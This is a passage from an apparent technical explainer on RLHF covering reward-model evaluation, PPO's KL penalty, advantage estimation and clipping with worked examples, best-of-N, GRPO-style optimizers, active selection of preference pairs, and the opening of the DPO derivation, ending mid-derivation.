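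Some of the reward model's mistakes can help training. Suppose the correct reward is 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all the others, and the policy writes the mediocre one far more often than the best. With correct rewards, training first concentrates on the mediocre response and can get stuck there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives that response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues designed a measure of accuracy that does not penalize mistakes about responses that score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the result of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but still weakly. They measured improvement with another reward model and, in a further test, a GPT judge, so the study does not show how people would have rated the policies.

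Two other 2026 studies found similar gaps with reward models that write out their judgments as text. *R-Align* trained the same policy with two such models that scored similarly on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained policies for creative writing. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, yet they produced worse policies in seven of eight matched settings. Those judges had also been trained differently, and a larger learned judge decided which policies were better, so the result does not isolate the effect of reasoning. But the researchers found that an earlier, less accurate version of the same judge could train a better policy than the finished one.

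*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores match PPO results much more closely than those of other benchmarks. For general use, Malik and colleagues suggest that developers apply the training recipe of the highest-scoring reward model to their own starting model, rather than download that reward model.

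## How PPO turns the score into training

The reward model gives a finished response one number, but training has to change the probabilities of individual tokens. PPO therefore estimates how much better or worse than expected each token turned out. It makes the better ones slightly more probable and the worse ones slightly less probable, and then has the policy write new responses.

### One iteration

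PPO needs four networks. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason PPO is hard to run on large models. The last column shows the networks' sizes, in parameters, for the largest InstructGPT.

| Network | What it is for | Changes during PPO? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | writes the responses | yes | 175 billion |
| Reward model | scores each finished response | no | 6 billion |
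| Reference model | supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | no | 175 billion |
| Value network | predicts the reward still to come | yes | 6 billion |

One iteration of InstructGPT's training went as follows:

1. The policy wrote 512 responses to customers' prompts.
2. The reward model scored each response once, at its end.
3. The program subtracted a KL penalty at every token.
4. The program used the value network's predictions to estimate how much better than expected each token had turned out.
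5. The program split the responses into eight groups of 64 and updated the policy and the value network after each group.

Ouyang and colleagues trained for 256,000 episodes, or 500 iterations. They had about 31,000 prompts, so the policy wrote about eight responses to each. The program used each response in one update and then discarded it.

### A reward for every token

The KL penalty compares the probability that the policy gave a token with the probability that the reference model gives it in the same place. For token t, the reward is

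−β × log(π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ))

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β is the KL coefficient, which was 0.02 for InstructGPT. At the last token, the program adds the reward model's score, r(x, y). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the rewards for the whole response add up to

net reward = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Suppose a response scores 1.5 and its log-probability ratio is 10. The policy is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to write this response as the reference model is. The penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, which leaves a net reward of 1.3. A 40-token response reaches a ratio of 22,000 if the policy makes each token only about 28% more probable than the reference model does.

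If the policy is less likely than the reference model to write a response, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a small bonus. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the penalty its name. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response and positive otherwise.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. It also discourages the policy from writing nearly the same response every time, because a policy that puts all its probability on a few responses moves far from the reference model.

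### Crediting individual tokens

PPO uses the value network to divide the credit for a score among the tokens. It reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the net reward still to come. If the prediction rises after a token, that token probably helped.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the response that scored 1.5 has only four tokens, with log ratios of 2, 5, 1 and 2.

| Token | Reward | Prediction before it | Prediction after it | Surprise | Advantage |
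|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.40 | 0.29 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The surprise, which textbooks call the temporal-difference error, is the reward at the token plus the change in the prediction:

δₜ = rewardₜ + V(after token t) − V(before token t)

where V is the value network's prediction. After the last token there is nothing left to earn, so V is zero. The four surprises add up to 0.5, the difference between the 1.3 that the response earned and the 0.8 that the network predicted from the prompt alone.

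A token's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the policy's average choice at that point. PPO usually estimates it with a method called generalized advantage estimation, which adds later surprises to the token's own, with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The table uses λ = 0.95, the value that Stiennon and colleagues chose. The second token shows why λ matters. The prediction fell after this token, but the response went on to do well, so the token's advantage is still positive. With λ = 0, its advantage would be −0.40, and PPO would make the token less probable. With λ = 1, PPO would leave out the later predictions and subtract the prediction just before the token from the total reward from that token on, which gives 0.34.

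Zheng and colleagues describe the choice of λ as a trade-off between bias and variance. A low λ makes the estimate depend on a value network that may be wrong, while a high λ makes each token's estimate depend on the good or bad luck of all the tokens after it.

Subtracting a predicted reward from the actual reward removes much of the noise from PPO's updates. Without the prediction, PPO could multiply each token's update by the reward that followed, and the policy would still move in the same direction on average. But if most rewards were positive, each batch would raise the probability of nearly every token the policy wrote, including those in poor responses, and only a very large number of samples would cancel out the error.

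It also makes up for scores not being comparable between prompts, because the value network can learn which prompts tend to get higher scores.

Both OpenAI teams started the value network from the reward model, which can already score complete responses. PPO then trains the value network to reduce the squared error of its predictions. In the earlier work by Ziegler and colleagues, the policy and the value function shared one network. Stiennon and colleagues separated them because updates to the value function could damage the policy early in training. In their comparison, the separate networks reached a higher reward but needed more memory.

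### Keeping each step small

The advantages in one batch are rough estimates, so a large change to the policy could do more harm than good. PPO limits the change by tracking the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the response:

ratioₜ = π(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ)

Training then maximizes the average, over all tokens, of

min(ratioₜ × Aₜ, clip(ratioₜ, 0.8, 1.2) × Aₜ)

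where "clip" turns any value below 0.8 into 0.8 and any value above 1.2 into 1.2. These limits come from InstructGPT's clip setting of 0.2.

Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.30 when it wrote the response. If the advantage is positive, raising the probability improves the objective only up to 0.36. If the advantage is negative, lowering it helps only down to 0.24. Taking the minimum matters when a probability has moved the wrong way. If the token has a positive advantage but other updates have lowered its probability to 0.20, the minimum is the unclipped term, so training can still bring the probability back up.

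Clipping removes the incentive to go past the limit but doesn't prevent it, because all tokens share the same parameters and updates meant for other tokens can push this token's probability past 0.36. Clipping has no effect on the first of the eight updates in an InstructGPT iteration, because the policy has not changed yet and every ratio is 1. It probably mattered more for Stiennon and colleagues, who went through each batch four times.

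The clip limits how much the policy can change in a single iteration, because it compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch. A token whose probability rose by 20% in every iteration would still go from 0.001 to 0.85 in 37 iterations. The KL penalty limits the total change across iterations by comparing the policy with the frozen reference model.

Zheng and colleagues tested many variations of PPO on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and concluded that such constraints on the policy are the most important factor in stable training. They also advise developers to monitor response length and KL divergence, because these reveal instability better than the reward does.

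### What the objective aims at

PPO tries to maximize the average net reward. If a program could list every possible response, it could calculate the best policy directly. Zeng and colleagues give the solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes each response's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Here is the calculation for three responses with β = 1:

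| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Product | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

Response C has the highest reward, but a policy that always wrote C would incur a penalty of log(1/0.1) = 2.3. Its net reward would be −0.3, lower than the 0.5 it would get by keeping the reference probabilities. The best probabilities give an average net reward of 0.77. Each response's net reward is then also 0.77, so moving probability from one response to another gains nothing.

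Under this formula, the target policy gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference model, however high its reward. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt leaves the target policy unchanged, because the extra factor appears in both the product and Z(x) and cancels.

A smaller β lets the rewards dominate. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. In the example, C would get practically all the probability. A real policy at this optimum would mostly write responses that the reference model almost never produces, provided they scored slightly higher. The reward model has learned little about such responses, which is how over-optimization arises. InstructGPT's 500 iterations almost certainly stopped far short of this optimum, so the length of training and the size of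 the updates probably restrained the policy as much as β did.

A program cannot calculate Z(x) for a real prompt because there are too many possible responses, so PPO has to approach the best policy through samples. (DPO rearranges the formula so that Z(x) cancels out.)

### Best-of-N as a rival

Developers can get higher-scoring responses without training the policy. In best-of-N, the SFT model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

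This also changes the probabilities of responses, by an amount that follows from N alone. Take a response that outscores a share u of the SFT model's responses. It wins if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and it could be any of the N samples. Best-of-N therefore makes it N × u^(N−1) times as probable as before. With N = 8, the very best responses become eight times as probable, and a response in the middle of the range becomes one sixteenth as probable. The average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses is the KL divergence from the SFT model:

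KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula assumes that ties and repeated responses are rare. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare best-of-N with PPO. The table gives KL divergences in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. All the models except the last have 1.3 billion parameters.

| Method | KL from the SFT model |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 1.2 |
| Best of 64 | 3.2 |
| Best of 512 | 5.2 |
| PPO, β = 0.10 | 3.8 |
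| PPO, β = 0.07 | 9.4 |
| PPO, β = 0.05 | 19.0 |
| PPO, β = 0.05, 6.7 billion parameters | 14.0 |

To move 14 nats from the SFT model, best-of-N would need an N of about 3 million, but PPO's responses at that distance are not necessarily as good as the best of 3 million. Stiennon and colleagues found that when PPO and best-of-N reached the same average reward, labelers judged their responses similar in quality, but the PPO policy was farther from the SFT model. They did not publish the underlying figures. If this is right, part of PPO's movement doesn't raise the score. A likely reason is that best-of-N selects on the score alone, while each PPO update changes parameters that also affect many other choices of wording.

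So in this experiment PPO had no advantage in quality at a given reward. It does use less compute per request, because a PPO policy writes one response while best-of-64 has to write and score 64. But PPO also requires training, which took about 320 GPU-days for the model with 6.7 billion parameters, or about 28 GPU-seconds for each of the run's million episodes. For a model that will answer only a few thousand requests, best-of-N could easily use less compute overall.

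### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model that always ranks responses correctly always picks the best one. With PPO, the size of the gaps between scores matters too. Suppose the reward model gives 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 to the three summaries the policy usually writes, and −2 to nonsense it never writes. The ranking may be perfect, but the advantages will be around 0.01, so the policy will hardly change. With β = 0.02, a log ratio of only 0.5 already brings a penalty of 0.01, which is as much as the reward gained by replacing one summary with the next better one.

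*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this problem using *reward variance*, the variance of the scores among a policy's own responses to a prompt. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Accuracy doesn't help, because it depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses. The paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast if it gives one good response a much higher score than the others.

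The researchers tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. An existing reward model stood in for human judges and defined the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of comparisons that used the policy's own responses. They also made a flattened version of the true reward, which kept the ranking of responses but reduced the gaps between their scores. The table shows four of the seven rewards, all on the same scale.

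| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, all comparisons from the policy | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Learned, no comparisons from the policy | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward, flattened | 100% | 0.111 |

Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. Across the five learned reward models and the flattened one, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two.

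The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The researchers calculated it from only six reward models, one of which they had built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models, and in some cases fell. High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but the true reward did not rise correspondingly because that model was inaccurate.

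Since the variance depends on what the policy writes, a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another. Razin and colleagues found that the best of the four public reward models changed with the policy. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues saw so little benefit from some of the most accurate reward models on their benchmark. The table also supports collecting comparisons of the policy's own responses. Reward models trained on these comparisons had about twice the variance of those trained on comparisons of other models' responses, and were more accurate on the policy's responses.

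### Removing the value network

Several newer optimizers estimate advantages without a value network by returning to REINFORCE, an older and simpler method that treats the whole response as a single action. REINFORCE subtracts a baseline from the response's reward and multiplies the update for every token by the difference.

In RLOO, a REINFORCE variant, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. GRPO subtracts the whole group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipped ratio, as the objective in *Flat-RLVR* (2026) shows. GRPO's KL penalty, if there is one, is usually a separate term in the objective instead of part of the reward.

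Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt, with these rewards:

| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| 0.1 | −0.80 | −1.34 |

Within one prompt, the two sets of advantages differ only by a constant factor. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that subtracting the group's average always gives the RLOO advantage up to a constant, so what sets GRPO apart is the division, which changes how much weight each prompt gets.

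RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage, so they cannot distinguish a good opening from a bad ending except by comparing many responses. However, they don't require developers to train a value network. How much this saves depends on the network's size, which was the same as the policy's in the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues but only about a thirtieth of the policy's in the largest InstructGPT. PPO can also learn from a single response per prompt, while RLOO and GRPO need more than one.

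GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 produce practically the same advantages as rewards of 0, 1 and 2. This doesn't fully solve the problem of low reward variance, because if a gap of 0.01 is just an error in the reward model, GRPO amplifies the error too.

When responses are scored only as right or wrong, a whole group can get the same reward, which leaves no difference to amplify. Bay and Yearick prove that when k of a group's G responses are right, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight, this is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when one is right, and zero when all or none are. If the policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time, about two thirds of such groups contain no right answer and so contribute nothing. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be wasted in this way across a collection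 of 215,608 mathematics problems.

Two variants of GRPO address these properties. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all the same and samples replacements. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. On the same mathematics problems, it would raise these questions' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

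### What open recipes use

Most developers who published their training methods in 2025 and 2026 used GRPO or a close variant. DeepSeek used GRPO for R1 in January 2025. For DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, it trained separate specialist models with SFT and GRPO, then combined them by on-policy distillation (DeepSeek, 2026). In this process, a single model writes responses and learns to match the probabilities the specialists assign to those responses.

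The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) publishes the data and code behind its models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated the later training of AI2's OLMo 2 using AI2's own code for SFT, DPO and GRPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) also starts with SFT, followed by training on preferences and then reinforcement learning in a system called OlmoRL. When *WildTrace* (2026) ran GRPO on Olmo 3's data, it used groups of eight responses and clipping limits of 0.2 downward and 0.272 upward. With the higher upper limit, a token with a probability of 0.30 could rise to 0.38 in one iteration before the incentive to raise it ended, compared with 0.36 under a limit of 0.2. This gives improbable tokens more room to grow, which helps keep the policy's responses varied.

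*APPO* (2026) attributes DAPO, which also raises the upper limit, to ByteDance, and another optimizer, CISPO, to the Chinese company MiniMax's M1 project. CISPO caps the weight of an update where PPO's clip would block it.

These choices are weak evidence about which optimizer is best for RLHF, because much of this reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check. Some researchers do use the simpler methods with learned rewards. Razin and colleagues chose RLOO because it needs far fewer resources than PPO and had performed competitively. Bhaskar and colleagues trained their chat models with GRPO. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses GRPO, to train a model to present several viewpoints in one answer.

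## How a few judgments become a reward for every response

PPO and newer related algorithms need a score for every response the policy writes. People judge far fewer responses than that, and they usually finish before the policy has written most of its responses. The reward model provides *amplification* by scoring responses that no person has judged, including responses to new prompts. It predicts these scores from choices people have already made, so the scores add no new information about people's preferences. Christiano's *iterated amplification* is a separate proposal to train AI systems that help people evaluate work they could not evaluate well alone.

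A simple measure of amplification is the number of training episodes per human judgment. It varies enormously between projects and is surprisingly small for InstructGPT.

### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues had people compare video clips, one to two seconds long, of a robot or game player. The reward model gave a reward to each of the many small time steps in a clip and added them up to score the clip, so a choice between two clips helped set the rewards of steps that nobody had judged individually. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the model never gave any choice a probability above 95%.

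The researchers compromised on the length of the clips. On the robot tasks, single frames would have required many more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people needed a while to work out what was going on, so the researchers looked for the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to the length of the clip.

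Most of the tests used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the learning system. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score. They could then compare training on human choices with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. To see how much human error mattered, they also replaced the human judges with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

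On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a jointed robot move to the right as fast as possible, robots trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained with the true reward. With 1,400 choices from the program, they did slightly better. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behavior that usually comes before success, which makes success easier to find. Human choices were usually between half as useful as the program's and equally useful, depending on the task.

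On one task, people did better than the program. They were told to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, and this was a better guide than the small bonus for staying upright in the true reward. However, each result with human feedback comes from a single run, and on two tasks one of the researchers did the judging.

The seven Atari games were harder, and the results were mixed even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 choices from the program were enough for the player to match or approach the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. On Seaquest and Q*bert, the program's choices also brought the player close to that level, but more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the player improved a great deal but never caught up.

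In the games, human choices often trained the player about as well as 40% fewer choices from the program would have. The researchers attribute this to mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and uneven work rates, which meant that many choices covered the same short stretch of training. On Q*bert, the player trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, human choices worked better than the true reward. A player that moves at random seldom earns points because it seldom overtakes another car, but people rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

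The method is most useful when no reward exists. The researchers trained a simulated robot to do backflips, landing upright each time, with 900 comparisons made in under an hour. They used another 800 to train a different robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to train the Enduro player to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. They gave all the feedback themselves, and the evidence is a set of videos because there was no true reward to measure against.

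The paper reports that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's experience. For the Atari games, its settings imply a share of at most 0.55%. A run lasted 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. People made 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, so they saw at most about five hours of play. The system trained for about 9,000 steps per comparison. The labor for one game cost about as much as the computing.

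People made these choices throughout training. The first 500 comparisons for each game showed a player that moved at random. After that, the researchers asked less and less often, and on the planned schedule about half of the comparisons arrived in the first fifth of the run. (Asking for all of them at the start worked badly.)

Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reduce the labor further by fitting a simple regression model to the early preferences in a robotics task and using it to predict later ones. This replaced up to 30% of the human input without much loss of reward. But a program had generated those "human" preferences from the true reward, and real preferences are probably harder to predict.

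### The count for language models

For language models, the ratio of episodes to judgments is far lower. The table counts a response once for each comparison or ranking it appears in, and covers one PPO run per project.

| | Summarization (6.7B) | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 64,832 comparisons | 33,207 rankings |
| Responses in those judgments | 129,664 | 133,000 to 299,000 |
| Episodes | 1,000,000 | 256,000 |
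| Episodes per judgment | 15 | 8 |
| Episodes per response judged | 7.7 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

The InstructGPT figure is a range because labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt. If they ranked nine for every prompt, they ranked more responses than the policy wrote in the whole PPO run. The rankings give between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, or somewhat fewer because Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties. The pairs could therefore also outnumber the PPO episodes.

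If a person takes one minute to judge a response, scoring all 256,000 episodes by hand would take about 4,300 hours, or two years of full-time work. At the same rate, ranking the responses used to train the reward model would have taken between 2,200 and 5,000 hours. So for a single run of InstructGPT, the reward model may have saved no human time. One minute is probably too low for the rankings, because labelers first rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it. But a higher figure would raise both estimates.

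The summarization project saved time. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours for their comparisons. Having people judge a million summaries would take 16,700 hours at one minute each, or 33,000 hours at two minutes each, which is closer to the time their labelers needed per comparison.

### Scores on demand

A more important benefit for InstructGPT was getting the scores on time. Each of its 500 training iterations needed scores for 512 new responses before the next could begin. People could not have judged the responses of iteration 300 in advance, because the policy that produced them existed only after 299 rounds of updates. If they had taken a week to judge them afterwards, the whole run would have had to wait.

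At one minute per response, one person would need about eight and a half hours to judge a batch of 512. OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors, all working together, would have needed about 13 minutes per batch and 108 hours for the run, or two to three weeks of ordinary working days. That is possible, but all 40 would have had to be available throughout, and the computers holding a 175-billion-parameter policy would have been idle while the contractors read. The larger summarization model used batches of 256, so its training would have had to stop for judging about 3,900 times.

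The reward model lets people do their judging before the PPO run and at their own pace. They can take breaks, ask the researchers questions and correct a misunderstanding before it affects the policy. Their judgments can also be reused. Ouyang and colleagues trained one reward model and used it for PPO models of three sizes, each with and without pretraining text. Those six runs contain about 1.5 million episodes, or 46 for every ranking, and scoring them by hand would have taken some 25,600 hours. The researchers also tried many other settings for the KL penalty and the pretraining text, and they would surely have run fewer experiments if each had needed its own round of human scoring.

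### How far the scores have to reach

The reward model extends human judgments to new prompts as well as new responses. Stiennon and colleagues had about 117,000 Reddit posts for training and 64,832 human comparisons. Even if each comparison covered a different post, at least 52,000 posts had no human judgment of any summary. For those posts, the policy's reward depended on how well the reward model generalized from other posts.

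The new responses are a greater risk, because PPO keeps changing them. Stiennon and colleagues list the source of almost every summary their labelers compared, and about 23% of the comparisons included at least one summary from an earlier PPO policy. The rest used only the posters' own summaries and summaries from supervised models, some of them chosen by best-of-N selection. The final policies were trained against the final reward model, so their summaries could not have been in the comparisons used to train it.

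Summaries from the earlier PPO policies probably made the final reward model more reliable, because they were the closest available to the ones it would have to score. The researchers write that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose whatever seemed best at the time.

### Choosing which pairs to label

If each judgment has to serve for many responses, developers might get more from the same amount of labor by carefully choosing which pairs people judge. This is called active selection. In an early example from 2017, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and asked people about the ones on which three reward models disagreed most. This method sometimes did worse than choosing pairs at random.

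Suppose the three models give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning. At least two of them must be badly wrong, and a human's choice between the clips will help correct them. If all three give 50%, the clips are probably about equal and there is less to learn. The researchers called their method a crude approximation. Ideally, they wrote, a system would estimate how much a human's answer about each pair would improve the result, and ask about the pairs with the highest estimates.

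*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a different rule, which is to ask labelers about near-ties. It gives a mathematical guarantee on how many labels its method needs, and the number depends on the problem. Near-ties are useful because, in the Bradley-Terry model, they give more information about the gap between the two responses' scores. The information from one choice is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the labeler prefers the first response. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.95, so a near-tie gives about five times as much information as a pair with an obvious winner.

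But *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs with a large difference in quality were more useful for training, so a precise estimate of the gap between two similar responses may matter less. In the study, 30 open models answered each prompt, and a group of small reward models estimated every answer's score and the uncertainty of that estimate. One of the paper's methods, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. Suppose answer A has an estimated score of 2.0 ± 0.5, B has 0.5 ± 0.2, and C has 1.0 ± 1.5. A could beat B by at most 2.5 − 0.3 = 2.2, but it could beat C by as much as 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3.0. DeltaUCB therefore picks A and C, although B has the lowest estimated score.

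An AI judge then rated the chosen answers in place of a person. The researchers used each set of pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, to train an ordinary reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model, which averaged 0.506 on four tests of the policy and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

| Pairs used for training | Answers judged per prompt | Gain of the policy | Gain of the reward model |
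|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| A large Qwen model over a tiny one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Asking about the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than asking about random ones. The last row shows the result of assuming, without any judging, that a 32-billion-parameter model always gives a better answer than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. This produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, since training on answers from only two models gives it little chance to learn what makes other answers good or bad.

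The savings were also much smaller for reward models than for DPO. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two best methods trained a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. A reward model needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match one trained on the full set without selection. That saving of about a third is the more relevant figure for RLHF with PPO. Selecting pairs this way reduces only the number of judgments, and generating 30 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computing.

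When all the candidates come from the policy itself, even these savings may disappear. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, collecting new judgments from AI judges as the policy changed. Their method first selected the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in the reward that DPO implies. Selecting pairs this way had no consistent advantage over selecting them at random, and it made each cycle of selecting, judging and updating take about 20 times as long.

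Selecting pairs did make one weak model, Gemma 2B, more stable. When Oh and colleagues trained it to be harmless, some runs with random pairs collapsed, and accuracy on standard tests fell by about 10 to 12 points on average with two of the judges. Runs with selected pairs lost almost no accuracy. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

These results are compatible with those of Melikidze and colleagues. A pool of answers from 30 models of very different sizes contains some large gaps in quality, and random pairing will often miss them. Answers from a single policy are more alike, so a selection method has fewer such gaps to find. Oh and colleagues similarly suggest that a policy's own responses are so informative that random pairs work well. But they tested only one selection method, and another might do better.

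*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain with responses from a single policy. The team at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, updating the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. In the basic version, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and a judge compares two of the 16, chosen at random. The updated reward model then ranks all 16, and the policy learns from the highest and lowest as well as from the judged pair. The policy also writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts, without any judgments, and learns from those the reward model ranks highest and lowest. In each round, the reward model, trained on the 64 new comparisons and the earlier ones, scores 2,048 responses, or 32 for every new comparison.

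The full version also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and uses this to decide which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000 comparisons of the SFT model's responses. The researchers extrapolate that the advantage will reach a factor of 1,000 at a million comparisons. They also changed several other things, including when they collected the comparisons and how they updated the policy, so the tenfold reduction can't be attributed to selection alone. They put the gains from earlier work on selection at a factor of two to five.

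A simulator made all the choices in this experiment. It was a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, and it picked each winner at random with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. Its errors therefore have exactly the form the smaller reward model assumes, and none come from fatigue or misreading a prompt. The simulator also judged the final policies. People didn't label the selected pairs in any of these three 2026 experiments, and they may find some of those pairs, especially near-ties, unusually hard to judge, since labelers agree with one another less when two responses are similar.

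Developers can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats choosing the pair and the annotator as a single decision, because the information gained from a comparison depends on who makes it. A specialist who errs on one comparison in ten provides 0.53 bits of information per comparison, while a labeler who errs on three in ten provides 0.12. On that measure, it is worth paying the specialist up to about four times as much per comparison.

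## Whether a separate reward model is needed

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on people's comparisons of responses, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. This seems simpler, since a reward model's scores add no information about people's preferences beyond the comparisons it learned from. DPO takes little compute and works well, but in most controlled experiments, training that includes a reward model has produced better policies.

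### The no-new-information argument

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, base the argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that anything computed from data contains at most as much information about the source as the data do. A thousand comparisons carry at most 1,000 bits about what labelers prefer. A reward model trained on them carries no more than that, and probably less, because no network fits its data perfectly. The limit stays the same even if the policy then writes a million responses and the reward model scores them all.

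The reward model also draws on its pretraining, but so does the policy, which usually starts from a similar or larger network. PPO's one extra input is a set of unlabeled prompts, which show what users ask for but not which answers they like.

However, the theorem limits only how much information is available, and training also depends on how much of it the algorithm uses. The clues in a sudoku determine the whole solution, but finding it still takes a lot of work. So the argument shows that a reward model is unnecessary in principle, but not that direct training works as well in practice.

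### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. Its derivation starts from the formula for the policy with the highest average net reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

PPO starts with a reward and looks for this policy. DPO reverses the question and asks which reward would make a given policy the best one. The derivation has four steps:

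1. Take the logarithm of both sides, which gives log π*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).
2. Solve for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
3. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.
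4. Replace π* with π, the policy in training.

The result is the DPO loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

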